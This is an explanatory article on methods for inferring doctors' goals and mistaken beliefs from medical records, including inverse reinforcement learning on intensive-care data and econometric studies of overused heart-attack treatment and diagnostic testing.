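Another doctor might not care about blood pressure but like giving the drug. Giving it has a reward of 1, and everything else has a reward of 0. The difference between the two actions is again 1, so this doctor also starts the drug 73% of the time. We couldn't tell the two doctors apart from their orders, no matter how many patients like this one we observed.

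There is a general recipe for producing such look-alikes. Take any function c(s) of the patient's state and change the rewards to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + c(s) − γ × (expected c of the next state)

The change moves reward between a state and the actions that lead to it, without changing any choice probability. Van der Laan and colleagues explain that, under the soft-optimal rule, every reward function that produces the same behaviour has this form. The scale of the rewards is also arbitrary, as with the logistic rule.

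The two doctors would behave differently if the drug changed. Suppose a new version restores normal pressure in every patient. The doctor who wants normal pressure would now give it 80% of the time, while the one who likes giving the drug would stay at 73%. This matters because researchers often want to learn goals to predict behaviour in new circumstances. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez argue in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* that software built on goals will generalise better than software that copies rules such as "if the pressure is low, give a vasopressor". They may be right when the goal is correct, but reward functions that fit the old records equally well can predict different behaviour in these new cases.

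A mistaken belief about treatment causes a further problem. In the table, three invented doctors all give the drug's risks a reward of −1.

| Doctor | Rise in the chance of normal pressure that the doctor expects from the drug | Value of normal pressure | Patients given the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | 50 points (correct) | 4 | 73% |
| Brown | 25 points (too low) | 4 | 50% |
| Costa | 50 points (correct) | 2 | 50% |

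Brown has the same goals as Ahmed but underestimates how well the drug works. Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that doctors know the true transition probabilities. An analyst who makes that assumption will wrongly conclude that Brown, like Costa, cares half as much about blood pressure as Ahmed does. A hospital might then warn Brown about the dangers of hypotension instead of providing the drug's trial results, which Brown needed to see.

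### Goals defined over "what if" outcomes

One way to narrow the possibilities is to insist that the reward depend on what each treatment would do to the patient. Bica, Jarrett and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, define it as a weighted sum of predicted outcomes. For a cancer patient, the reward of an action might be

w₁ × (predicted tumour volume) + w₂ × (predicted side effects)

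Both weights should be negative, since a doctor wants less of each. If w₁ is further from zero, the doctor is treating aggressively.

The method first trains a model to predict the patient's next measurements under each possible treatment, given the whole history so far and adjusting for confounding by indication. It then tries a set of weights, finds the best policy for those weights, and compares the outcomes this policy would produce with those under the doctors' own decisions. It adjusts the weights and repeats until the two sets of outcomes are close.

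Bica and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated patients whose doctor weighted tumour volume at −0.3 and side effects at −0.7. Their method came closest to those weights over ten runs. A version that used only the latest measurements failed to recover them.

They then used MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the MIMIC-IV hospital database, to study 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics. The inferred policy matched 83.4% of the doctors' actions, compared with 70.1% to 77.5% for four other methods. Lowering the patient's temperature had the largest weight, followed by the white blood cell count, which often rises in infection. The authors note that this agrees with clinical practice, because doctors start antibiotics when these signs suggest infection and consider stopping when the signs return to normal.

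That explains well what prompts doctors to prescribe, but it probably doesn't describe their goal. If they wanted to lower the patient's temperature, they could often use paracetamol. Presumably they want to clear the infection, but the data include only its signs.

The method estimates a doctor's goal, not the doctor's beliefs about treatment. The expected effects come from the analyst's model, so a doctor who expects different effects will appear to have different priorities. Bica and colleagues sensibly offer the weights only as a description of how doctors are "effectively behaving", without claiming that doctors calculate these quantities.

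#### When a straight line gives the wrong goal

A weighted sum also cannot represent a preference for a middle range, which is where doctors usually want blood pressure or temperature to stay. It can only treat higher values as better or lower values as better. In *Extracting Expert’s Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021) therefore replace each weight with a curve, so that a measurement can contribute most to the reward in the middle of its range. The reward is still a sum over measurements, in a form statisticians call a generalised additive model.

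Two kinds of reward, one a weighted sum and the other built from curves, were fitted to 9,404 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III, with four levels each of fluids and vasopressors. The reward is learned by having one part of the system generate treatments while another is trained to distinguish them from the doctors' own. The policy from the weighted sum matched 74.8% of the doctors' actions, and the one from the curves matched 74.7%.

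The two rewards nevertheless imply very different goals. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. With the curves, the reward falls sharply once lactate passes 2, as a doctor would expect, but with the weighted sum it rises with lactate. The weighted sum also rewards lower systolic pressure, although doctors were treating these patients for low pressure, and it scores a coma above full consciousness. Its policy never uses vasopressors. Chang and colleagues suspect that a straight line fits some measurements so badly that the model compensates by reversing the direction of related ones.

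A high match with doctors' actions is very weak evidence that a method has found their goals. Much of the match may come from imitation. The policy was initially kept close to one that copied the doctors, to stabilise training, and without this step the match fell from 74.7% to 12.9%.

The curves have faults too. They give high rewards to a dangerous systolic pressure of about 200 and to low blood oxygen. The main argument for preferring them is that they mostly agree with clinical guidelines. That is a reasonable check on the method, but an analyst who selects rewards for agreeing with guidelines cannot then use them to find out whether doctors share the guidelines' aims. The simulation provides better evidence. When the true reward was curved, the policy from the curves scored −0.894, close to the ideal policy's −0.883, while the policy from the weighted sum scored −6.449.

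### Beliefs about the patient's disease

The methods described so far assume that the patient's state is known. In diagnosis, the doctor has to work it out from test results. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023) introduces INTERPOLE, a method for estimating how doctors do this.

INTERPOLE represents a doctor's belief as a set of probabilities, for example a 60% chance of normal functioning, 30% of mild cognitive impairment and 10% of dementia. After an action a and a test result z, the belief b changes to b′:

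b′(s′) ∝ O(z | a, s′) × Σ b(s) T(s′ | s, a)

T is the doctor's idea of how the disease progresses, and O is the doctor's idea of how often each result occurs in each state. The doctor uses T and O to update beliefs by Bayes's rule, but both may be wrong, so the resulting beliefs can be wrong. Each action has a typical belief attached to it, and the doctor is most likely to choose the action whose typical belief is nearest to the current one. The method estimates all of these quantities together from the recorded actions and results.

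#### A doctor who trusts a test too much

A simulation shows why it helps to allow for mistaken beliefs when inferring a doctor's goals. The simulated doctor thought a diagnostic test missed fewer cases of disease than it did. The doctor tended to declare a patient healthy after two negative results, when about 90% confident. INTERPOLE recovered that figure. A method that assumed the doctor understood the test correctly put the threshold at about 70%.

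In an invented example, a patient has a 50% chance of disease at first, and healthy people test negative 90% of the time. The doctor thinks the test misses 30% of cases, but it actually misses 60%. After two negative results, the doctor calculates the chance that the patient is healthy as 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.09) = 90%. The correct figure is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.36) = 69%. If the doctor then treats the patient as healthy, an analyst who uses the correct figure will conclude that the doctor is reckless, when the doctor is in fact cautious but badly informed.

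This is encouraging, but the simulated doctor reasoned in just the way that INTERPOLE assumes. Real doctors may not.

#### Brain scans for suspected Alzheimer's disease

The real data came from 1,737 patients in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, who had visits every six months. At each visit, doctors decided whether to order a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan, which shows whether the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, has shrunk. They also had a rating of the patient's dementia symptoms.

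In 6.5% of patients, the inferred belief that the patient was deteriorating jumped to near-certainty immediately after a late scan. Hüyük and colleagues regard these as apparently belated diagnoses. One such patient had no scan at the first two visits, though the usual policy would have strongly favoured one, and might have been diagnosed 12 months earlier. They also estimate that 19% of scans may have been unnecessary, because no possible result would have changed the inferred belief much.

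These percentages depend on beliefs that nobody observed. INTERPOLE had an AUC of only 0.60 for predicting scans, and a neural network trained only to copy decisions reached 0.61, so the decisions were hard to predict from these data. The Initiative is also a research project, and doctors can order a scan because the study schedule requires it, whatever they believe. The flagged cases might be worth reviewing, but a hospital should not count them as errors.

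In the INTERPOLE paper's survey of nine clinicians, all nine preferred a chart of the inferred beliefs to a list of past tests and actions, and seven preferred INTERPOLE's description of the policy to a reward function. This shows that the clinicians found the explanations clear, but it doesn't show whether the explanations are true.

INTERPOLE estimates a doctor's belief about the patient. It does not identify the doctor's goal, since a doctor with a given level of doubt may order a scan to be thorough or to reassure the family. In this study it also does not measure belief in a treatment, because the only action was ordering a test.

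### Limited rationality and optimism

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) offers a framework that covers goals and both kinds of belief. It starts from a planner, a mathematical procedure that turns a decision-maker's characteristics into behaviour. Those characteristics can include a reward function, a discount factor and mistaken ideas about how the world works. The analyst fixes some in advance and estimates the rest from the recorded decisions.

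In the main example, the decision-maker seeks reward but is penalized for mental effort, with separate penalties for departing from default ways of acting, picturing how the world works and updating beliefs. The sizes of these penalties are meant to describe traits such as how flexible a doctor's decisions are, how optimistic their beliefs are and how they handle surprises.

An analysis can infer a goal, a belief about the patient or a belief about treatment, depending on which of these the analyst estimates and which the analyst assumes. For example, Doctor Brown gives the vasopressor to 50% of patients. If we fix the value of normal pressure at 4, we infer that Brown underrates the drug by half. If we instead fix the drug's effect at its true size, we infer that Brown places a low value on normal pressure. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour reveals nothing useful unless the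 analyst assumes something about the planner. Their framework makes those assumptions explicit, but the analyst still has to justify them with evidence from outside the treatment records.

### What intensive-care doctors seem to want

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez tried to infer doctors' goals in treating hypotension. They used 16,502 patients from MIMIC-III, divided each stay into half-hour steps and sorted the doses of fluids and vasopressors into 25 combinations. Intensive-care doctors had described thinking in ranges, such as an acceptable or a worrying blood pressure, so the researchers chose five measurements, used a computer to divide each into low, medium and high, and gave each of the 243 possible combinations its own reward.

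| Method | Match with doctors' actions |
|---|---|
| Direct imitation | 73.69% |
| Unrestricted reward | 71.08% |
| Reward based on ranges | 64.43% |

The reward that people can read is about seven percentage points less accurate than the unrestricted one at matching clinicians' actions. Some actions were far more common than others, so even a crude rule might match a good share of clinicians' choices.

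High blood pressure and good urine output received high rewards, while low blood pressure and low urine output combined with a fast heart rate received very low rewards. An intensive-care doctor who reviewed the results agreed that these were the aims of treatment. The boundary for low pressure was about 47, which was lower than he expected, but he thought it made sense because a doctor might act at 55 to keep a patient from reaching 47. The results were less convincing in the middle of the scale, where the model sometimes put more weight on creatinine than on blood pressure, although these treatments can do little about creatinine.

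The highest and lowest rewards were similar each time the researchers ran the method, but the order of those in between varied. The study therefore supports the broad conclusion that doctors try to avoid low blood pressure and failing kidneys, but not a detailed ranking of their priorities. The only reviewer was a doctor who saw the results before judging them, and it is easy to find reasons for a result after seeing it. In a stricter test, several doctors would have ranked the combinations before seeing the results.

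### Removing decisions far from the consensus

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the recorded decisions were nearly optimal. If some were poor, the inferred goals will be partly wrong. To address this, *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues, 2024) estimates the reward function twice. It first uses all the patients, then calculates how far the expected reward of each action fell short of that of the best available action, and averages this shortfall over each patient's stay. It then discards the patients with the largest average shortfalls and estimates the reward function again from the rest.

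They applied this to 4,488 patients with hypotension and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, all from MIMIC-IV. In the main analysis they removed half of the patients in each group. The trends were similar when they removed 20% or 80%.

The share of patients removed was much the same across groups defined by race, insurance, language and marital status, except that the method removed Hispanic or Latino patients with sepsis more often. Among patients with hypotension, however, the gap between actual and consensus treatment was larger for some groups:

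| Groups compared | Difference in average reward lost | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White patients | 0.0098 | 0.026 |
| Medicaid and Medicare patients | 0.0111 | 0.0098 |
| Single and married patients | 0.0138 | reported as 0 |

In each row, the first group had more to gain from consensus treatment. Medicaid is public insurance for people on low incomes, and Medicare mainly covers older people. The paper's introduction reports the differences for sepsis, but its results and discussion report them for hypotension and none for sepsis.

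Bovenzi and colleagues suggest that Black patients may receive worse care and that married patients may benefit from having someone to speak up for them. Both are plausible, but the differences in inferred reward are tiny, about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, and are based on only 349 Black patients and 246 Medicaid patients. Nobody knows how many lives or days in hospital a difference of 0.01 represents.

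#### Is consensus a fair standard?

If departures from the consensus were harmful, we might expect more deaths among the patients removed. The researchers found no association between removal and death in hospital (p = 0.29 for hypotension and 0.51 for sepsis). They correctly reply that death is a crude measure and that patients differ in how ill they are at the start. Confounding could therefore hide real harm, but almost the only support for the claim that these decisions were poor is that other doctors would have done something else.

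Other doctors can be wrong, as in the Quebec hospitals, where heart-attack patients with bundle-branch block often went untreated despite the trial evidence. In a hospital where most doctors withheld treatment from these patients, this method could discard the few who followed the evidence and make the consensus look cleaner. As the authors recognise, the first round of learning also includes the poor decisions the method is meant to remove. They propose removing fewer patients at a time and repeating the process from different starting points. This would help with unstable estimates but not with a mistake most doctors share.

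Clinicians may not even agree on how to treat hypotension. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez found no widespread agreement on how to apply the guidelines, and Bovenzi and colleagues note that many intensive-care units have no specific protocol for it. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (2022) analyzes 15,653 intensive-care stays to find the situations in which doctors' choices differ most. When doctors disagree for good reasons, the fact that a decision is unusual is poor evidence that it was bad. All of these studies used records from one Boston hospital, so any consensus could be a local habit.

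Distance from the consensus still seems useful for choosing cases to review, but it is a poor basis for grading doctors. A senior doctor could read the notes of the most unusual cases and might find an error, or a good reason that the data left out.

Another approach lets doctors have different goals. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, sort decision-makers into groups with different preferences and look for rules that all of them obey. So far they have tested this only on simulated travellers crossing a small grid, some of whom preferred grass and others rocks. The method correctly learned that water was forbidden, but it also marked some harmless squares as forbidden because no traveller had visited them. In a hospital, it might similarly mistake an untried treatment for one that all doctors consider unsafe.

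### What researchers can now estimate reliably

Different reward functions can fit the same decisions, but some conclusions are the same for all of them. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the difference in long-run value between two policies does not depend on which of these reward functions is used. An analyst can calculate this difference by using the logarithm of the treatment probability as if it were the reward.

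In the two-step example, the logarithm of 73% is about −0.31, and the logarithm of 27% is about −1.31. Always giving the drug is therefore better than always waiting by 1, the same difference we got from the doctor's real goals (2.6 − 1.6). The analyst did not need to know whether the doctor valued normal pressure or simply liked giving the drug. The analyst can use the same reasoning to work out how much the doctors would lose, by their own standards, if a hospital stopped offering one treatment.

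The paper also provides a way to calculate valid confidence intervals for such estimates, even when flexible machine-learning models supply the treatment and transition probabilities. Earlier flexible methods generally lacked this guarantee. With it, a researcher could report how much doctors' decisions favour one protocol over another, with a margin of error.

The guarantee holds only if the doctors follow the soft-optimal rule, know the true transition probabilities and use a discount factor that the analyst also knows. Every treatment must also have some minimum chance of use in every state, which is unlikely for large doses in patients who are nearly well. The comparison must keep the same discount factor and transition probabilities, so it cannot predict what happens when a better drug arrives. If the doctors are mistaken about a treatment, as Brown was, even a very narrow confidence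 interval can surround the wrong answer.

To estimate the reward function, the analyst has to add a convention that selects one version. Analysts often give one reference action, such as doing nothing, a reward of zero in every state. This convention suits medicine badly, though it may suit a shopper who can leave without buying anything. In the two-step example, it would force the value of normal pressure to zero and assign all the reward to giving the drug, so Doctor Ahmed would appear to like giving vasopressors and not care what happens afterwards.

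Van der Laan and colleagues also allow the convention to come from other data, such as direct measurements of reward under a known policy. A hospital could try something similar by asking its doctors how good or bad they consider each state under a standard treatment, then using the answers to set the scale.

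## Using patient outcomes to detect mistaken beliefs

Analysts can rule out some explanations of a doctor's choices if they also know what happened to the patients. Clinics A and B in the earlier example treated the same share of their patients, but clinic A expected a larger benefit and had a higher threshold. If both clinics are right about their own patients, the treatment should help those at clinic A more. If it helps both groups equally, at least one clinic is mistaken.

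Chandra and Staiger (2017), in *Identifying Sources of Inefficiency in Health Care*, turned this idea into a method. They wanted to know why some American hospitals gave reperfusion therapy to many more heart-attack patients than others did, even when the patients were similar. Some hospitals may have treated people who were unlikely to benefit. Others may have had a **comparative advantage** in reperfusion, meaning they were better at it relative to their own usual care. A hospital with this advantage should give reperfusion to more patients, because its patients gain more from it. Even a hospital that is only average at reperfusion can have this advantage if its usual care is poor.

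### Separating skill from threshold

In Chandra and Staiger's model, the benefit that a hospital can expect from treating a patient is

α + xβ + v

Here α is the hospital's comparative advantage, xβ is the part of the benefit that the patient's recorded characteristics predict, and v is the part that depends on facts the staff can see but the record lacks. The hospital treats the patient if the total is greater than t. The staff therefore treat whenever v is greater than −I, where

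I = α + xβ − t

Suppose that v varies in the same way among patients at every hospital. The treatment propensity then depends only on I, so two patients with equal propensities have equal I, even if they are at different hospitals. To find the average benefit among treated patients, we can replace α + xβ with t + I:

average benefit among the treated = t + I + (average v among patients with v > −I)

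The terms after t depend only on I, so they cancel when we compare treated patients who had the same propensity at two hospitals. Any difference in benefit then equals the difference in t.

In an invented example, unrecorded facts raise or lower each patient's survival benefit from treatment by up to 10 percentage points, with every value in that range equally likely.

| | Ashford | Barton |
|---|---|---|
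| Average benefit if the hospital treated everyone (points) | 4 | 1 |
| t (points) | 0 | −3 |
| Patients treated | 70% | 70% |
| Average benefit among treated patients (points) | 7 | 4 |

Both hospitals have an I of 4, so they treat everyone whose v is above −4, which is 70% of patients. The average v among those patients is 3. Ashford's treated patients therefore gain an average of 4 + 3 = 7 points and Barton's gain 1 + 3 = 4, a gap of 3 that equals the difference in t. If Barton's staff became 3 points better at giving the drug, they would treat 85% of these patients, who would gain 5.5 points on average. Ashford's patients with an 85% propensity gain 8.5 points, so the gap is still 3. Greater skill changes how many patients a hospital treats but not the benefit at a given propensity.

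Treated patients from groups that seldom get the treatment are especially informative. If a hospital treats only 5% of a group, those few are barely above its cut-off, so their average benefit is close to t. In this example, their average benefit would be 0.5 points at Ashford and −2.5 at Barton. If the treatment harms these patients on average, the hospital is using it too much.

A hospital's t is the smallest true benefit at which it treats, which may differ from the threshold its staff intend to use. Suppose the staff treat whenever they think the benefit is at least c, but they overrate it by m points for every patient. Then t = c − m. Barton's staff may know that the drug harms some patients and give it anyway, perhaps for the fee (c = −3, m = 0). Or they may want only to help their patients but overrate the drug by 3 points (c = 0, m = 3). Both give t = −3. We can use outcomes to separate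 skill from t, but we need other evidence to tell whether a low t comes from a mistaken belief.

### Heart attacks at 4,690 hospitals

Chandra and Staiger used data on 138,957 Medicare patients who had heart attacks in 1994 and 1995. Reviewers had copied detailed clinical information from the patients' charts. The patients were nearly 77 on average, and about 19% received reperfusion within 12 hours. Over 90% of those who received it got clot-dissolving drugs. Heart attacks suit the method because the main aim of treatment is survival and because hospital staff, not families, usually choose the treatment.

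The correlation between a hospital's treatment rate, adjusted for its patients' condition, and the benefit of treatment there was −0.02. It should have been positive if hospitals with high treatment rates were simply better at reperfusion. Yet the hospitals were good at ranking their own patients by benefit. The benefit roughly doubled with an increase of one standard deviation in a treated patient's propensity index, the estimate of I.

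At every treatment propensity, patients gained less from reperfusion at the third of hospitals with the highest adjusted treatment rates than at the third with the lowest, which may explain why treatment rates and benefits were unrelated. Among patients with less than a 20% chance of treatment, reperfusion appeared to reduce survival at hospitals with average or above-average treatment rates. Chandra and Staiger conclude that most hospitals overused reperfusion.

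The estimates also showed large differences in skill across hospitals. The standard deviation of t across hospitals was equivalent to about 5 percentage points of survival, roughly the benefit to the average treated patient, and comparative advantage varied by a similar amount. A rule that made all hospitals treat the same share of patients would therefore not account for real differences in their skill.

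#### How well the assumptions hold

The method assumes that hospitals tend to treat the patients who will gain most. Benefit rose with patients' propensity to receive the drug, which supports this assumption. If ability to pay or staff availability had determined who got the drug, there should have been no such rise.

It also assumes that v has the same spread at every hospital. If one hospital had better diagnostic equipment, its staff could identify the patients who would gain most, and its treated patients would do better at any given propensity. In the invented example, doubling the range of v would raise the average benefit among treated patients from 7 to 14 points at a hospital that treats 70% of them, and an analyst would mistake this for a higher t. Chandra and Staiger reason that a wider spread would also make benefit rise less steeply with propensity. They found almost the same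 slope at hospitals with high and low treatment rates, and at large and small ones. The slope was somewhat steeper at major teaching hospitals, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

Unequal diagnostic skill is still a serious concern. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) describes work on radiologists by David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu showing that differences in skill alone can look like overuse. A radiologist who knows that they often miss disease may sensibly act on weaker signs than a more skilled colleague would.

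The remaining assumption is that the charts contain enough information to remove confounding by indication from the estimated benefit. Chandra and Staiger checked their estimate against the nine trials that the Fibrinolytic Therapy Trialists pooled in 1994. The estimated effect of reperfusion on the log-odds of survival was 0.20 in the trials and 0.207 in the hospital data. The hospital estimate was 0.424 without adjustment for patients' characteristics and 0.192 after adjustment for only age, sex and race. Adding the many clinical details in the charts changed it little further, although those details strongly predicted both treatment and survival.

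This agreement is impressive, and much closer than Freemantle and colleagues achieved with spironolactone. But it concerns the average treated patient, whereas the evidence of overuse depends heavily on patients with low propensities for treatment, for whom the spironolactone estimates were most misleading. A few desperate attempts to save dying heart-attack patients could make reperfusion look harmful. Chandra and Staiger argue that this is less likely here because doctors must give the drug quickly, before they can see how the patient would do without it. The trials can't settle the question because they excluded many of the patients for whom the drug was risky.

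#### Mistaken beliefs or money

Chandra and Staiger then consider why t was so often below zero. They find no detectable relationship between benefit at a given propensity and hospital ownership, teaching status, size or similar characteristics (joint p = 0.96). This counts against the explanations that hospitals overtreated for profit or to give their doctors practice, since the problem should then have been worse at for-profit or teaching hospitals, respectively. For-profit hospitals did use reperfusion more often, but in the model this is due to comparative advantage.

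Chandra and Staiger therefore favour the explanation that hospitals have mistaken beliefs about their skill. A hospital has few patients from whom to learn how good it is at a treatment. The average hospital in this sample had 30 heart-attack patients, only about six of whom would have received reperfusion. Chandra and Staiger model the staff as receiving a noisy signal of their comparative advantage, perhaps from recent results, and multiplying it by a weight to form a belief. The best weight is the signal's reliability, the share of its variation that comes from real differences in skill. They estimate that the reliability was 0.065 and that hospitals used a weight of 0.154. If a hospital's signal is 10 points above average, the staff should believe that the hospital is about 0.65 points better than average, but they act as if it were 1.5 points better. The estimated signal was also more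 reliable at hospitals with more patients, as we would expect if staff learn from experience.

This explains why some hospitals have a lower t than others, but not why most of them overuse treatment. Staff who read too much into noisy results should underrate themselves about as often as they overrate themselves, so general overuse requires a cause that most hospitals share. That could be overconfidence, but it could also be fear of lawsuits or a payment system that rewards treatment everywhere. Comparing for-profit hospitals with others would not reveal a motive common to both. Mistaken beliefs are therefore better supported as an explanation for the differences between hospitals than for the overall level of treatment, though no one recorded what the staff believed in either case.

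#### What better decisions could gain

Chandra and Staiger estimate that the total benefit from reperfusion would increase by 44% if hospitals had perfect information about their comparative advantage and acted on it. A hospital with a t of −3 illustrates how they reach this figure. It wrongly treats patients whose benefit is between −3 and 0, and they lose about 1.5 points each on average. With a t of −6, about twice as many patients lose about twice as much each, so the total harm is about four times as large.

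On the log-odds scale, reperfusion raised survival by 0.05 when averaged over all patients, treated or not. Differences in t between hospitals lowered survival by 0.014, equal to 28% of that gain. General overuse lowered it by at least another 0.008, or 16% of the gain. The authors call the overuse estimate "more speculative" because they inferred the average t from patients with about a 5% chance of treatment.

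They also simulated a simpler policy that withholds reperfusion from patients whose recorded characteristics predict harm. About 18% of treated patients were in this group, and not treating them would raise the total benefit by 14%. A hospital could follow this policy without knowing how skilled it is, but it would have to trust the estimates for low-propensity patients.

Later data also suggest that hospitals often choose the wrong treatments for heart attacks. Chandra, Colla and Skinner (2023), in *Productivity Variation and Input Misallocation*, studied 1.6 million Medicare patients from 2007 to 2017. They reasoned that if hospitals were spending their money well, those that used more of a particular treatment should have no better survival than others that spent the same amount. But survival was higher at hospitals that made more use of proven treatments, such as suitable drugs and same-day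 angioplasty. At equal spending, one-year survival differed by 3.1 percentage points between hospitals at the 10th and 90th percentiles for poor choice of treatments. The study found underuse of effective care as well as overuse of ineffective care. It does not confirm that mistaken beliefs were responsible, and it describes the causes as less well understood.

### Diagnostic tests and missed heart attacks

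A doctor's decision to order a diagnostic test is easier to evaluate, because the result shows whether the patient had the disease. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) uses this advantage to study CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The data cover 1.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients. Only 6.9% of the scans led to a diagnosis.

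They estimated each doctor's threshold from the patients the doctor only just decided to scan. If few of those patients have clots, the threshold is low. By this measure, 84% of doctors tested too much. The researchers then compared how strongly each risk factor predicted a scan with how strongly it predicted a clot among those scanned. Doctors gave too little weight to known risk factors in a patient's medical history and, in some cases, too much to symptoms. They also scanned Black patients less often than others, despite their higher risk. Ending over-testing would raise the net benefit of scans by 60%, while choosing patients by giving each risk factor its proper weight would raise it by more than 300%.

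One weakness is that nobody knows how many of the unscanned patients had clots. If doctors left some apparently high-risk patients unscanned because they looked well, a model based only on the recorded facts would overestimate those patients' risk.

#### Too many tests and too few

Mullainathan and Obermeyer tried to overcome this problem by following what happened to untested patients. They studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. In 2.9% of visits, doctors tested for a blocked heart artery with a stress test, which monitors the heart during exertion, or with catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries. The researchers counted a test as positive if it led to bypass surgery or a stent, a tube that holds the artery open.

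They trained a model on 16,405 patient characteristics to predict which tests would be positive, then checked it on patients it had not seen. In the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1% of tests were positive, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. On average, testing cost $89,714 for each year of life it saved, which many health economists would consider good value. But a lot of the testing was wasteful. For the fifth of tested patients at lowest risk, the cost was about $1.35 million per year of life saved, and 62% of all tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

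Doctors tested only 38% of patients in the group with the highest predicted risk. This alone would not show a mistake, because the doctors had information that the model lacked. For patients with an available ECG, Mullainathan and Obermeyer added the recording to the model, and predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients, so the doctors had evidently noticed something reassuring.

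The researchers therefore counted how many untested patients died, had a dangerous heart rhythm or received a late diagnosis of a heart attack within 30 days. Clinical decision rules recommend considering a test if this risk is at least 2%. In the highest-risk group, it was about 8%.

Even among high-risk patients who received neither a test nor an ECG, 4.3% had one of these events. It seems that their doctors hadn't suspected a heart problem. If the doctors had recognised the danger but thought these patients too frail for surgery or a stent, they would still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless and helps them choose drugs.

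Testing too many low-risk patients while overlooking high-risk ones is better evidence of mistaken belief than overuse alone. A doctor who predicts risk correctly but profits from each test will have too low a threshold and test too many people, but won't overlook high-risk patients. A doctor who misjudges risk can make both errors.

#### The shift experiment

Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients who arrived during different shifts to find out whether more testing would have helped. Some triage teams, the staff who first assess patients, were more likely to make decisions that led to a heart test. Patients do not choose their triage team, so they could treat the shift as close to random after adjusting for the hour, day and time of year. For each patient, Mullainathan and Obermeyer measured how often other patients on the same shift were tested.

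On average, patients on high-testing shifts did no better than those on low-testing shifts. But among the fifth of patients at highest risk, the one-year death rate was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest, a reduction of roughly a third. Patients on the different shifts were similar in age, sex, income and most other recorded respects.

The direction of this result is believable, but the size is surprising. For a high-risk patient who arrived on a Monday evening, the chance of a test was 19.9% in the highest-testing tenth of shifts and 16.8% in the lowest. If tests alone explained the fall in deaths, most of these extra tests would have had to save a life. A separate model of the shifts gives a much wider range, from 5.8% to 32.3%, which would imply about one life saved for every ten extra tests, still a large effect. Chance may have exaggerated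 the effect, or alert triage teams may have improved care in other ways. The authors reply that better care in general should also have helped low-risk patients, and it did not. That is a fair point, though low-risk patients had less to gain from any improvement in care.

Clinicians on low-testing shifts tested fewer patients at every level of risk, including those who needed testing most. The same might happen if a hospital simply discouraged testing.

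#### How doctors seem to judge risk

Mullainathan and Obermeyer built risk models that used different numbers of patient characteristics. The model that best predicted whom doctors would test used 49 characteristics, but predicting who had a blockage took 224. The extra risk information in the larger model helped predict test results but not doctors' choices, so doctors apparently ignored it.

Doctors mostly gave sensible weights to the characteristics they used, except for chest pain. At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test. Doctors also seemed to make too little use of past laboratory results and vital signs, which are harder to take in at a glance. One suggested explanation is that doctors give too much weight to symptoms that stand out and fit the stereotype of a heart attack.

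The comparison covers only recorded information, so a doctor who uses 49 recorded facts and a lot of bedside observation would appear to have a simpler idea of risk than they really do. The results still suggest what a hospital might teach its doctors to look for.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated the analysis on 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients nationwide. They again found both errors. Doctors gave 53% of tests to patients who were unlikely to benefit, and the number of patients they missed was at least 18% of the number they tested. These insurance records contained no ECGs and did not show when each shift began, so the researchers could not repeat their best checks.

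### When outcomes can prove a mistake

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out general conditions under which outcomes can reveal a mistaken prediction, even if the decision-maker has private information. Suppose a doctor predicts risk correctly and tests every patient whose risk is above 5%, and no others. No group of tested patients should then have a lower rate of disease than any group of untested patients. If 3% of tested patients with chest pain have blockages, but at least 8% of untested patients with abnormal laboratory results do, then correct predictions combined with any single threshold cannot explain the doctor's choices.

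The argument requires some patient characteristics that affect the risk of disease but not the doctor's threshold for testing. If doctors have a good reason to accept more risk in patients with abnormal laboratory results, comparing those patients with others cannot show that the doctors' beliefs are mistaken. The analyst must also be able to put bounds on how many untested patients have the disease, for example by comparing doctors who see similar patients but test at different rates. Unless both conditions hold, the analyst can always explain the choices by a different threshold or by something the doctor saw that is not in the data.

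The test checks for systematic mistakes, given the available information. It would not detect a doctor who uses every recorded fact correctly but misreads something unrecorded. Rambachan applies the test to New York City judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. As Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, those decisions depend on predicting who would fail to appear in court. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct. This estimate does not measure how many doctors make systematic mistakes.

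### Guidelines for preventing strokes

Trials can provide a better standard for judging decisions than observational records, because random assignment prevents confounding by indication. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, used eight trials to assess how doctors treat atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Anticoagulants, which make blood less likely to clot, prevent many of these strokes but can cause dangerous bleeding.

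In 2006, American guidelines began advising doctors to use the CHADS2 score when deciding whom to treat. The score gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke. The 2006 and 2008 guidelines recommended an anticoagulant for patients with at least two points and allowed aspirin alone for those with fewer. Later guidelines replaced CHADS2 with a longer score, CHA2DS2-VASc, which also counts vascular disease.

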